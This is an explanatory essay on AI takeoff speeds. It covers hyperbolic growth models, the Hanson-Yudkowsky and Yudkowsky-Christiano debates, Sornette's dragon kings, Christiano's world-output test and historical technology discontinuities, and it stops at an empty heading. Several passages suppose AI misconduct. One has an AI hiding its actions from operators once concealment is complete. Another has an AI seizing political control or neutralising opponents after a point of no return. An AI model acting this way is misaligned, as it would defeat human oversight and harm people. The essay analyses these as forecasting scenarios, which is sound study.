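# Would a continuous hyperbolic AI takeoff still be a dragon king?

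## What are a takeoff, a hyperbolic curve and a dragon king?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to having capabilities far beyond human ones. Progress during a takeoff might be smooth but keep speeding up, following what mathematicians call a hyperbolic curve. The last and steepest part of the curve could be a continuation of the first part, in which case a careful observer could predict it from the earlier progress. It could instead be a dragon king, the physicist Didier Sornette's term in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) for an extreme event that lies outside the pattern of smaller events of the same kind because it was produced by an amplifying mechanism that was not fully at work in them.

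The difference matters for forecasting a takeoff. Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing much about what drives it. But if the end of the takeoff has its own cause, they have to find and monitor that cause, and they may learn little from decades of ordinary progress about how far the takeoff will go.

### Takeoff and the foom debate

The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord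 (2026) applies the term even when humans still do almost all the work, and even when the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition the loop already exists, since AI systems help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how much each round adds to the next, which Good's argument does not specify.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky expected that an AI past a certain point would improve itself so much that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, a burst nicknamed "foom". Hanson gave this a small chance. He thought innovation comes from a large economy whose members copy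 and supply one another, so AI would more probably raise growth across the economy than let one project outgrow everyone else. Hanson also distrusted the mathematics, because a model that includes two things that speed each other up but omits whatever slows them down will show growth going to infinity. In practice, he wrote, dozens of factors interact, and they usually produce exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

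Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's forecast as gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. But in the 2011 debate, Hanson counted the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three disruptions, each of which made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster within a very short time. His doubt was about whether one small group could keep the gains to itself.

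The two sides disagreed about more than how long a takeoff would last. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as about sixty doublings of capability in about a week, and Yudkowsky replied that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. It is therefore more useful to distinguish takeoffs by shape than by duration. A sudden takeoff breaks sharply from earlier progress, while a continuous takeoff has no jump in capability. Older texts call these "fast" and "slow", which is misleading because a continuous takeoff may finish early.

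Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later recast the dispute as one about how much further improvement each unit of improvement in intelligence produces. He compared this number to the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear pile. If the number is less than one, the process fizzles out. If it is slightly more than one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If the number is far above one and the returns come quickly, the result is Good's intelligence explosion.

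The comparison with a nuclear pile is helpful, but it doesn't show what makes growth hyperbolic. In a pile with a fixed multiplication factor above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, and a larger factor only makes the exponential steeper. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising as the quantity grows.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every unit of time, so each doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling is faster than the last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that many scenarios of fast AI takeoff depend on the possibility of hyperbolic growth.

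One equation covers both cases:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The feedback exponent b determines the shape of the curve. (Ord writes r for 1 + b.) If b is zero, the speed is proportional to A and growth is exponential. If b is below zero, growth is slower than exponential, and at b = −1 the curve is a straight line. If b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, because doubling A more than doubles the speed.

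To solve the equation for positive b, it helps to follow A^(−b) in place of A. That quantity shrinks at the constant rate bk, and at the moment it hits zero, A is infinite. Writing t* for that moment, the blow-up date, gives

A = [bk(t* − t)]^(−1/b)

and dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate

g = 1/(b(t* − t)).

So the growth rate depends only on the exponent and the time left until t*. The curve is smooth before t*, with no kinks or jumps, which is why a continuous takeoff can also be hyperbolic.

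Suppose b = 1 and 24 months remain. A is then proportional to one over the time left, so it doubles whenever the time left halves. The first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. The growth rate starts at about 4 per cent a month. After four doublings, A is 16 times its starting value, 1.5 months remain, and the growth rate is 67 per cent a month. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting value and about 17 hours remain. An exponential that doubled every 12 months would take ten years to grow that much.

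Doubling times shrink more slowly when the exponent is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last: half as long for b = 1, about 71 per cent for b = 0.5, and about 93 per cent for b = 0.1. A hyperbola with a small exponent can therefore look like an exponential over several doublings, particularly if the measurements are noisy.

The halving series is older than the foom debate. Ord traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 supposed that AI had taken over making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years.

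In 2001, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* misused such a series. The reader started from a doubling time of 18 months, halved it at each step, and calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in the message *Re: The Dazzle Effect* that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it would start only once human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing chips. The reader's arithmetic was correct, but a blow-up date is meaningful only if the formula already applies, and in 2001 the feedback it describes had not begun.

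Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and he treats t* as a date before which something outside the formula must take over. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction in finite systems usually bends the curve into an S-shape far before the singularity, though nobody knows where the bend will come for AI research. Even so, a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may fit across an enormous range of capability, because so many doublings happen in the final stretch.

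There is one exception, which depends on how A is measured. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at the tasks in question, A becomes infinite. This is possible because it only means that accuracy on those tasks has reached 100 per cent. Ord gives this example as a warning about certain measures of intelligence, and does not suggest that unbounded intelligence could arrive this way.

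Not all accelerating growth is hyperbolic. Ord imagines a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Under a hyperbola, the growth rate g satisfies 1/g = b(t* − t), so a plot of 1/g against time is a straight line that falls to zero at the blow-up date, t*. In Ord's example, 1/g goes from 10 to 5 to 3.3 to 2.5, and the curve flattens out without ever reaching zero.

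### Power laws, black swans and dragon kings

The term "dragon king" comes from the study of extreme events. Many collections of events or objects have a power-law tail, meaning that the share of them larger than x falls as x^(−μ), where μ is a fixed positive number. With μ = 1, something ten times as large is ten times as rare, and with μ = 2 it is a hundred times as rare. The sizes of French cities follow such a law with μ close to 1. The usual explanation is that towns of all sizes grow by similar percentages, apart from luck, so a large city is a small town that kept growing. Sornette notes that when large and small events follow the same power law, it is natural to infer that one mechanism produced them all and that the very large ones are not exceptional.

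"Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, high-impact event that nobody could have foreseen from past experience. Sornette connects the idea with power laws because, if a large event starts the same way as a small one and just doesn't stop, nothing beforehand shows how large it will become. But a power law describes a set of events, and whether any of them is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has fitted a power law expects occasional very large events, even without knowing when they will happen.

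A dragon king is an event that is too large for the power law its relatives follow and was amplified by something not fully active in them. "King" alludes to monarchs whose fortunes lie beyond the distribution of wealth among their subjects, and "dragon" to an animal of a completely different kind. Paris is the standard illustration. The other French cities lie close to the power law, while Paris is several times larger than that law predicts. Sornette treats Paris as the most interesting point on the graph and explains its size by centralised government, which over centuries made the city ever more pivotal to the country. The misfit can be measured from the city sizes, but the explanation rests on French history. Establishing that an event is a dragon king takes several kinds of test. Sornette argues that there is some hope of predicting dragon kings, because a separate mechanism may leave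 traces before it has run its course.

### A trend or an outlier

Sornette documents dragon kings in six systems, none of which involves technological progress, so applying the term to AI stretches it. A dragon king is extreme compared with a population of smaller, related events, but a takeoff would happen only once. It might be compared with earlier accelerations in economic growth or with earlier parts of the same curve, and whether it counts as a dragon king could depend on the comparison.

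One possible answer is that a continuous hyperbolic takeoff would be a trend. If a single equation, with the same k and b, has governed progress all along, the feedback was present from the start. The explosive ending would follow from that feedback and need no new explanation, however dramatic it was to live through.

According to the other candidate answer, the takeoff would be an outlier with its own mechanism. For most of the history of computing, people did the research that produced better machines. Once AI systems do the research, a feedback loop that was absent or very weak becomes strong, and the exponent may rise from around zero to well above it. A curve fitted to the earlier years would then miss the feedback that produces the takeoff.

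These answers may be compatible. Research could pass from people to machines gradually, so that a new mechanism takes over without a jump in the curve. Paris grew over centuries, and it still lies far from the line that fits the other French cities. The takeoff could also be foreseeable and still be a dragon king, since Sornette regards dragon kings as predictable to some extent.

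## Why might a continuous takeoff finish sooner than a sudden one?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a continuous hyperbolic takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called it a "slow takeoff", but he did not mean that AI would take longer to change the world; one section is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated that claim and most of the essay in a long online dialogue.

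### How weaker AI brings the end forward

Christiano argues for continuity by claiming that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that an AI slightly worse than a superintelligent one would have almost as big an impact. If both claims are true, weaker systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds a superintelligent one. Christiano thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim because he thinks a small improvement in an AI can make an enormous difference to what it achieves.

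Christiano also expected investors to make powerful AI arrive sooner. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and to collect six months of huge profits.

The weaker systems also help build their successors, so the whole process would finish sooner. In the dialogue with Yudkowsky, Christiano described a point at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Yudkowsky asked whether one slow step, such as journal editors approving papers, would invalidate the prediction. Christiano answered that he meant the field's overall output, including any real bottlenecks, so he would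 be wrong if human gatekeepers permanently held that output down.

He also gave a reason to expect no jump when machines overtake people. Human culture overtook biological evolution as a source of change when it became about as fast as evolution. Similarly, AI should overtake human researchers when the two are roughly equal in speed. By the time an AI could double its capability in ten seconds, an earlier one that took a year to do so would already have overtaken people.

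The online essay *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* lists other ways in which weaker AI speeds up AI progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds.) Useful products attract money, talent and computing power to the field, and AI that replaces workers in other jobs frees some of them to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI is not very valuable until it crosses some threshold, so it does little to speed up research before then.

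The essay also illustrates the argument roughly with a graph of AI research speed over time. The area under the curve is total progress, and the threshold requires the same total in both worlds. The sudden world has the lower curve, so it reaches the threshold later.

### A worked example

None of these writers gave numbers for this, but the growth equation dA/dt = kA^(1+b) can provide some. Suppose capability must rise from 1 to 64, which is six doublings, and the first doubling takes two years.

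If AI gives its developers no extra help as it improves, b is zero and every doubling takes two years, so capability reaches 64 after 12 years. If b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. The six doublings then take 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years, so capability reaches 64 after 6.0 years. In the formula, capability becomes infinite at 6.8 years, when capability without feedback is still below 11.

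The areas match because research proceeds through six doublings in both cases. This takes 12 years without feedback, at half a doubling a year, and six years with feedback, at an average of about one doubling a year.

In the world with the sudden takeoff, progress is steady for 12 years. AI systems are of little help to researchers until capability reaches 64, when recursive self-improvement begins and growth explodes. In the other world, progress speeds up throughout and reaches the same capability in half the time.

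How much time feedback saves depends heavily on the exponent b. With b = 0.1, the six doublings take 10.2 years, so feedback saves less than two years. With b = 1, they take 3.9 years.

### Arrival, duration and steepness

In the example, the "slow" takeoff finishes six years before the "fast" one. Raymond Arnold (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that these terms had caused years of needless argument. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. He worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would conclude that they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. He weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be faster on average, since AI resources would be feeding into more AI resources all along.

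"Fast" can refer to at least three quantities. The arrival date is when AI reaches some level of capability, such as 64 in the example. The duration is the time between the milestones that mark the takeoff's start and end. The steepness is the growth rate at a given moment. One reader of Arnold's post objected that "fast" naturally means the slope of the curve, which is not how Arnold's title uses it.

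Forecasts of takeoff duration are hard to compare because forecasters choose different milestones. Another commenter on Arnold's post noted that a "slow" takeoff means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Some people measure from when AI doubles the speed of AI research, others from when it multiplies that speed by ten, and some don't count a takeoff as finished until AI nears the limits of intelligence.

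None of the three quantities determines whether a takeoff is continuous. A third commenter imagined a case in which AI improves smoothly with computing power and superintelligence needs an enormous training run. In that case, the first AI able to transform the world needs about a third as much computing power, so it arrives only a year before superintelligence, and the takeoff is smooth and short but comes late.

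Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reviews a model with a similar shape. The model's creator, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, simulated AI progress in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. In his central forecast, AI went from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them in about three years, with no jump. Human-level AI arrived only around 2043, a date that already looked late to Alexander in 2023. Alexander compared the takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

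Delaying feedback makes the takeoff arrive later but doesn't change how long it takes. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. In the example, suppose they wait until capability reaches 16, in year 8. The doubling time then drops overnight from two years to six months. The last two doublings take ten months, the same as when feedback operates from the beginning, but capability reaches 64 in year 8.9 instead of year 6.0.

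The delay therefore adds 2.9 years before capability 16 and none after it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives reasons to value the later period more. During that period, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments, which often respond to events, would have something to respond to. One reader pointed out that the paper's graph showed a sudden and a continuous takeoff reaching the top on the same date. The reader argued that the world would have more time overall if developers waited to deploy any AI tools until they could build a superintelligence.

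### When a jump wins the race

So far both worlds have had to climb all the way to 64, but someone who believes in sudden takeoff may deny that this is necessary. Suppose instead that researchers can find a key insight at capability 4 that takes AI straight to 64. Even without help from AI, they find it in year 4. The continuous world has reached only about 6 by then and needs almost two more years to reach 64, so the sudden takeoff finishes first.

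Unassisted researchers reach capability 8 in year 6, with three of the six doublings left. The continuous takeoff finishes about nine days before that, so a sudden jump has to replace slightly more than the last three doublings to finish first.

| | Arrival: year capability reaches 64 | Duration: time from 16 to 64 | Steepness: length of last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback before 64 | 12.0 | 4 years | 2 years |
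| Feedback throughout (b = 0.5) | 6.0 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Feedback held back until 16 | 8.9 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Jump from 4, no feedback before it | 4.0 | none | none |
| Jump from 4, feedback before it | 3.4 | none | none |

The fourth row essentially shows Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's heading. In the dialogue, he called the phrasing "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects at a later date than he does. They expect those effects early only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable. That date depends on beliefs about how intelligence scales, so it cannot serve as a fixed point for comparing the two views. On the graph Yudkowsky considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. The curves for b = 0.5 and for the jump from capability 4 are related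 in the same way.

Alexander anticipated the difficulty in a footnote to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where he argued that if a great leap lies somewhere ahead, people will reach it sooner with AI helping with the research than they would alone. In the example, feedback brings the jump from capability 4 forward from year 4.0 to year 3.4, as the last row shows. Alexander's point is correct, but it compares one technology with and without feedback, while Yudkowsky was comparing two beliefs about what the technology is like.

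Yudkowsky's comparison is more relevant for someone trying to guess the date. Learning that the takeoff will be continuous would be good evidence that no early jump exists, and so that AI has to cover the whole distance step by step. That could delay the expected date by more time than feedback saves.

Forecasters' beliefs fit this pattern. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra compares fast and slow takeoffs that both start from full automation of scientific research in 2028, but adds that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect that automation to come later. Arnold noticed that Christiano likewise expected a takeoff that was both smoother and later. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* suggests why these beliefs go together. Someone who thinks each improvement in AI is hard to make will expect progress to be gradual and take a long time, while someone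 who thinks explosive growth needs little capability will expect it soon, before AI has had time to spread through the economy.

The essay originally had a bolder title, "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and claimed that this held "all else being equal". One commenter replied that this condition may be poorly defined, because any sudden scenario differs from any gradual one in many ways. The result can depend on whether "all else" includes total research effort, human research effort or the rules by which people allocate resources. The worked example holds human effort roughly constant and lets AI add to it. If it held total effort constant instead, every hour of AI research would replace an hour of human research, and the advantage of feedback would disappear by definition.

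The phrase "for every choice of AGI difficulty", which the essay adopted in response, rules out some of these comparisons, but another commenter showed that it still leaves the starting assumptions open, using two cases with invented numbers and the same AGI difficulty. In the first, both worlds would build AGI in year 20 without feedback. Feedback brings the gradual world's date forward, perhaps to year 10, so the gradual takeoff finishes first. In the second, both worlds build an AI half as difficult as AGI in year 20. The sudden world then reaches AGI at once, while the gradual world would take until year 30 without feedback. Feedback might bring that forward to year 25, still five years after the sudden world.

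These objections do not rule out the narrower claim that, on a given path of technical progress, AI that adds to the research effort makes the takeoff finish sooner. But one reader of the essay noted that a gradual takeoff gains nothing if investment in the sudden world has already reached the point where nobody could use more resources well. Another thought the claim had become almost trivial, since it means only that faster growth reaches a given level sooner. The size of the gain is not trivial, though, and it depends on b, which none of these arguments measures.

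### A test based on world output

Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check. He proposed that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, any growing economy would meet the definition, because the four years ending with a one-year doubling include that doubling.

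Yudkowsky expected the world to fail this test. In the dialogue, he mainly forecast that output would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Whether steady AI progress would show up in economic output is a separate dispute, but the test has a problem even if output follows a smooth hyperbola.

Suppose that world output obeys the same growth equation, with its own exponent b. If T years remain before the blow-up date, output will have doubled when T × 2^(−b) years remain. The doubling therefore takes

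T(1 − 2^(−b)) years.

Setting this equal to 4 gives the time left when the four-year doubling starts, T₄ = 4/(1 − 2^(−b)). Setting it equal to 1 gives the time left when the one-year doubling starts, T₁ = 1/(1 − 2^(−b)), which is a quarter of T₄. When the four-year doubling ends, T₄ × 2^(−b) years remain. For it to end before the one-year doubling starts, or at the same moment, that number must be at least T₁:

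4 × 2^(−b) ≥ 1, so b ≤ 2.

At b = 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, so the one-year doubling begins as soon as the four-year doubling ends. The eight-year and two-year version has the same limit, because its two doublings also differ in length by a factor of four.

With b = 3, each doubling takes an eighth as long as the last. The four-year doubling starts 4.6 years before the blow-up date. The one-year doubling starts 1.1 years before that date, when the four-year doubling still has seven months to run. Christiano's definition would therefore classify this takeoff as fast, although its curve has no jump or kink.

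A takeoff can also count as "slow" by the test and still finish in less than seven years. In the dialogue, Christiano put recent growth in world output at 3 to 4 per cent a year, which means a doubling about every 20 years. If b were 2 after one such doubling, the next would take five years, the one after that 15 months and the third less than four months. Output would reach infinity in the formula 6.7 years after the 20-year doubling ended.

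A sudden takeoff can also pass Christiano's test. Yudkowsky imagined a group that uses moderately advanced AI to persuade voters to accept open borders and more housing construction, which doubles world output in four years. Somebody then builds a far more powerful AI that ends the world. This scenario passes the test because the four-year doubling came first.

The test can fail even when nothing in the economy is hyperbolic. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides output into a part produced by AI and a part produced by everything else. The AI part grows smoothly, but it starts so small that it hardly affects the total until just before it dominates. Christiano replied with a rule of thumb for the simplest case, in which total output is the sum of AI output and human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do.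 Counting human output as one unit, the total then grows from two units to four. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is close to zero and the total is about one unit, so with a little growth in human output, the economy just completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling starts.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins earlier, when AI produces half as much as people do. Total output has then risen by only about 50 per cent in four years, plus any growth in human output, so the economy does not complete a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins. Christiano thought the output of the most general AI systems was already more than tripling each year. He still expected the actual takeoff to be slower than this model implies, mainly because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone.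 Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

In the same reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano put the probability that the world would fail his own test at between 40 and 50 per cent, up from 30 per cent when he wrote the essay. He put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary, and gave less than 10 per cent to the kind of abrupt leap that Yudkowsky's side of the debate had in mind.

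## Can AI progress be smooth and its effects still abrupt?

World output could rise smoothly or jump during a takeoff, and so could the inputs to AI research (money, computing power and researchers' time), the capability of the best AI systems, and the harm that AI does. One of these can rise smoothly while another jumps, so "continuous takeoff" is ambiguous unless we say which quantity is continuous. The choice of quantity also affects whether a takeoff could be a dragon king, because dragon kings are outliers in size, and size depends on what is measured. Paris, for example, is an outlier among French cities by population. A takeoff might be an outlier by deaths or economic growth even if AI capability stayed on its trend.

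Suppose a job has 100 steps and the AI must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes 0.6 per cent of jobs. At 99 per cent it finishes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. A rise of about five percentage points in reliability on each step therefore takes the AI from nearly useless to nearly dependable. In a follow-up to the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations and is worth almost nothing.

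### Yudkowsky's case for abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepted that some part of any technology's history is continuous. The Wright brothers, for example, built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane. But the prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower, because a machine can have nearly all the right parts and still have almost none of the finished machine's effect.

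Yudkowsky's main example was that chimpanzees have, he thought, at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans but have had far less than 10 per cent of the impact on the environment. Evolution needed fairly few new genes to produce the difference. He concluded that a small change in design can turn a mind suited to a narrow range of tasks into one that can learn almost anything, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

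Harm can also increase abruptly because an AI's incentives change. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, since they would probably catch it if it misbehaved. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, and its behaviour changes all at once even if its skill at concealment improved gradually.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason for forecasting that world output would stay on trend until the end. Output is the sum of a vast number of activities, and regulation limits many of them. He said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. In his view, only an AI powerful enough to bypass the economy would break the trend. If he is right, steady economic growth is no reassurance about what AI will do next.

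### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that optimisation gradually changes the measure being optimised, but other measures can change very fast. Evolution selected chimpanzees and humans for reproduction rather than usefulness, and the human ability to build a civilisation came as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expected usefulness to improve gradually.

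Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution, but doesn't establish what path AI will take. Humans exist, so designs that generalise as widely as we do are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

A week later the two disagreed about a more factual question. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, because primate brains had already been growing unusually fast. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than hominids could. He inferred that better mental algorithms had to come first. Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly brains should have grown if size were what mattered, and Yudkowsky had no calculation ready. The chimpanzee example shows that a large jump in effects is possible, but its cause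 is too uncertain for us to infer much about how likely such a jump is with AI.

Christiano's second argument was that heavy investment smooths progress. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano estimated that its successors were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which he attributed to how little anyone had spent on Go before a large company replaced individual programmers. He argued that where many companies already spend billions, the easy gains have already been made. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending ever rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky thought the money could go to the wrong approaches, as most spending on transport did when the Wright brothers were at work.

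Christiano also extended his argument that AI will overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast. He suggested imagining how long each AI system would take to go "foom" by its own efforts, and guessed that this time halves every year. If so, an early system can finish its foom before a later system that would foom faster.

He didn't work out how long the winning foom would take, but the answer follows from his assumption. If the time needed is T and it halves every h years, a foom that starts at date t finishes at t + T. Waiting brings the finish forward only while T is falling by more than a year per year. The earliest finish therefore comes when

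T = h/ln 2 ≈ 1.44h.

If the time a foom needs halves every year, the first foom to finish takes about 17 months. For a two-hour foom to finish first, that time would have to halve every 83 minutes.

This assumes that someone starts each foom as soon as it is possible, and that the time needed falls along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky disputed the second assumption. He and Christiano agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would never improve itself into a superintelligence however long it ran, so the time it needs is infinite. At some higher level of capability, the time becomes finite. Cotra suggested that they mainly disagreed about how long a foom would take at that level, with Yudkowsky expecting a short time and Christiano a long one. Capability could rise smoothly past that level in either case.

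### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano thought AI would develop like aeroplanes, semiconductors and most other technologies, and he thought Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) offers some evidence on how unusual nuclear weapons are.

The researchers collected inventions that people thought might have caused jumps, chose measures of progress for each, and extended the earlier trend. They measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800 today, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

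The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and 15 had a jump of a century or more. There were 88 jumps, but many were in trends so noisy that a jump meant little. Only ten events clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average for technology.

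*A prior for technological discontinuities* examines a broader set of 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those were confirmed by closer study, about 4 in 50 technologies would have a large and clear jump, and the essay suggests even this may be too high. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found the arguments that AGI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

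Several of the largest jumps disappear when the measure changes:

| Event | Measure that jumped | Measure that did not clearly jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message: 2,085 years | Speed of a message over about 1,400 words: a ship was still faster |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic: 351 years | Aircraft speed records: no jump above ten years until 1956 |
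| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive: about 7,000 years | Explosive power for the money |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the 1919 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every few years, but until 1919 none could fly the about 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. When their range reached that distance, the record rose to about four times its old value, because it reflected 16 years of gains in speed all at once.

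The Flyer was a new kind of machine, as Yudkowsky stressed, but people had to improve it for years before it mattered much, as Christiano expected. That gradual improvement still had an abrupt effect on Atlantic travel.

Abrupt effects can also be foreseeable. A ballistic missile has to reach a very high speed to cross an ocean, because it flies unpowered for most of the way. Grace notes that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have predicted a jump in the speed of intercontinental weapons.

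The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers extend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy ships. But a hyperbola that goes to infinity in the late 1860s fitted the size of those ships better, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of it.

On balance, the study supports Christiano's view. Large jumps were uncommon even in trends chosen to contain them, and they were concentrated in single features of products, such as the height of a building. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Overall performance improved more smoothly. However, Grace found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. A jump in AI might therefore mark the start of faster progress.

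### Economic output and the point of no return

Economic effects can also be abrupt without any threshold, because AI output starts so small. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI produces 1 unit and triples its output annually. Total output grows by 2 per cent in the first year, then by 6, 17, 43 and 90 per cent, although AI output grows at a constant 200 per cent a year. Growth in total output looks hyperbolic for a while, but it can never exceed that 200 per cent.

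Tripling is just slow enough to pass Christiano's four-year test. But in his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he added that AI research might accelerate long before the economy does. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI did as much work as millions of people. To transform the whole economy, AI would have to do the work of billions. He thought some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on the value assigned to AI research.

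Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Impacts researcher, objects to measuring takeoff by output at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but the two might result from different AI abilities and follow them after different delays.

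For example, AI might have to be cheaper than human workers before it can speed up the world economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. It might not even need to seize power if it could persuade governments to ignore the few people trying to stop it.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and claims only that the point of no return could come before growth accelerates. The precedent supports that limited claim, because a large and lasting shift of power happened while output stayed close to its earlier trend.

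He also describes the opposite case, in which a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, and the AI soon neutralises its opponents. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's test the takeoff is slow, although people lose control early.

A point of no return, however important, is a poor measure for identifying dragon kings. It either happens or doesn't, so nobody can rank it by size among smaller events of the same kind. Deaths or financial losses from AI failures would allow such a ranking, but their curves could look quite different from the curve of AI capability.

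### Coding assistants since 2021

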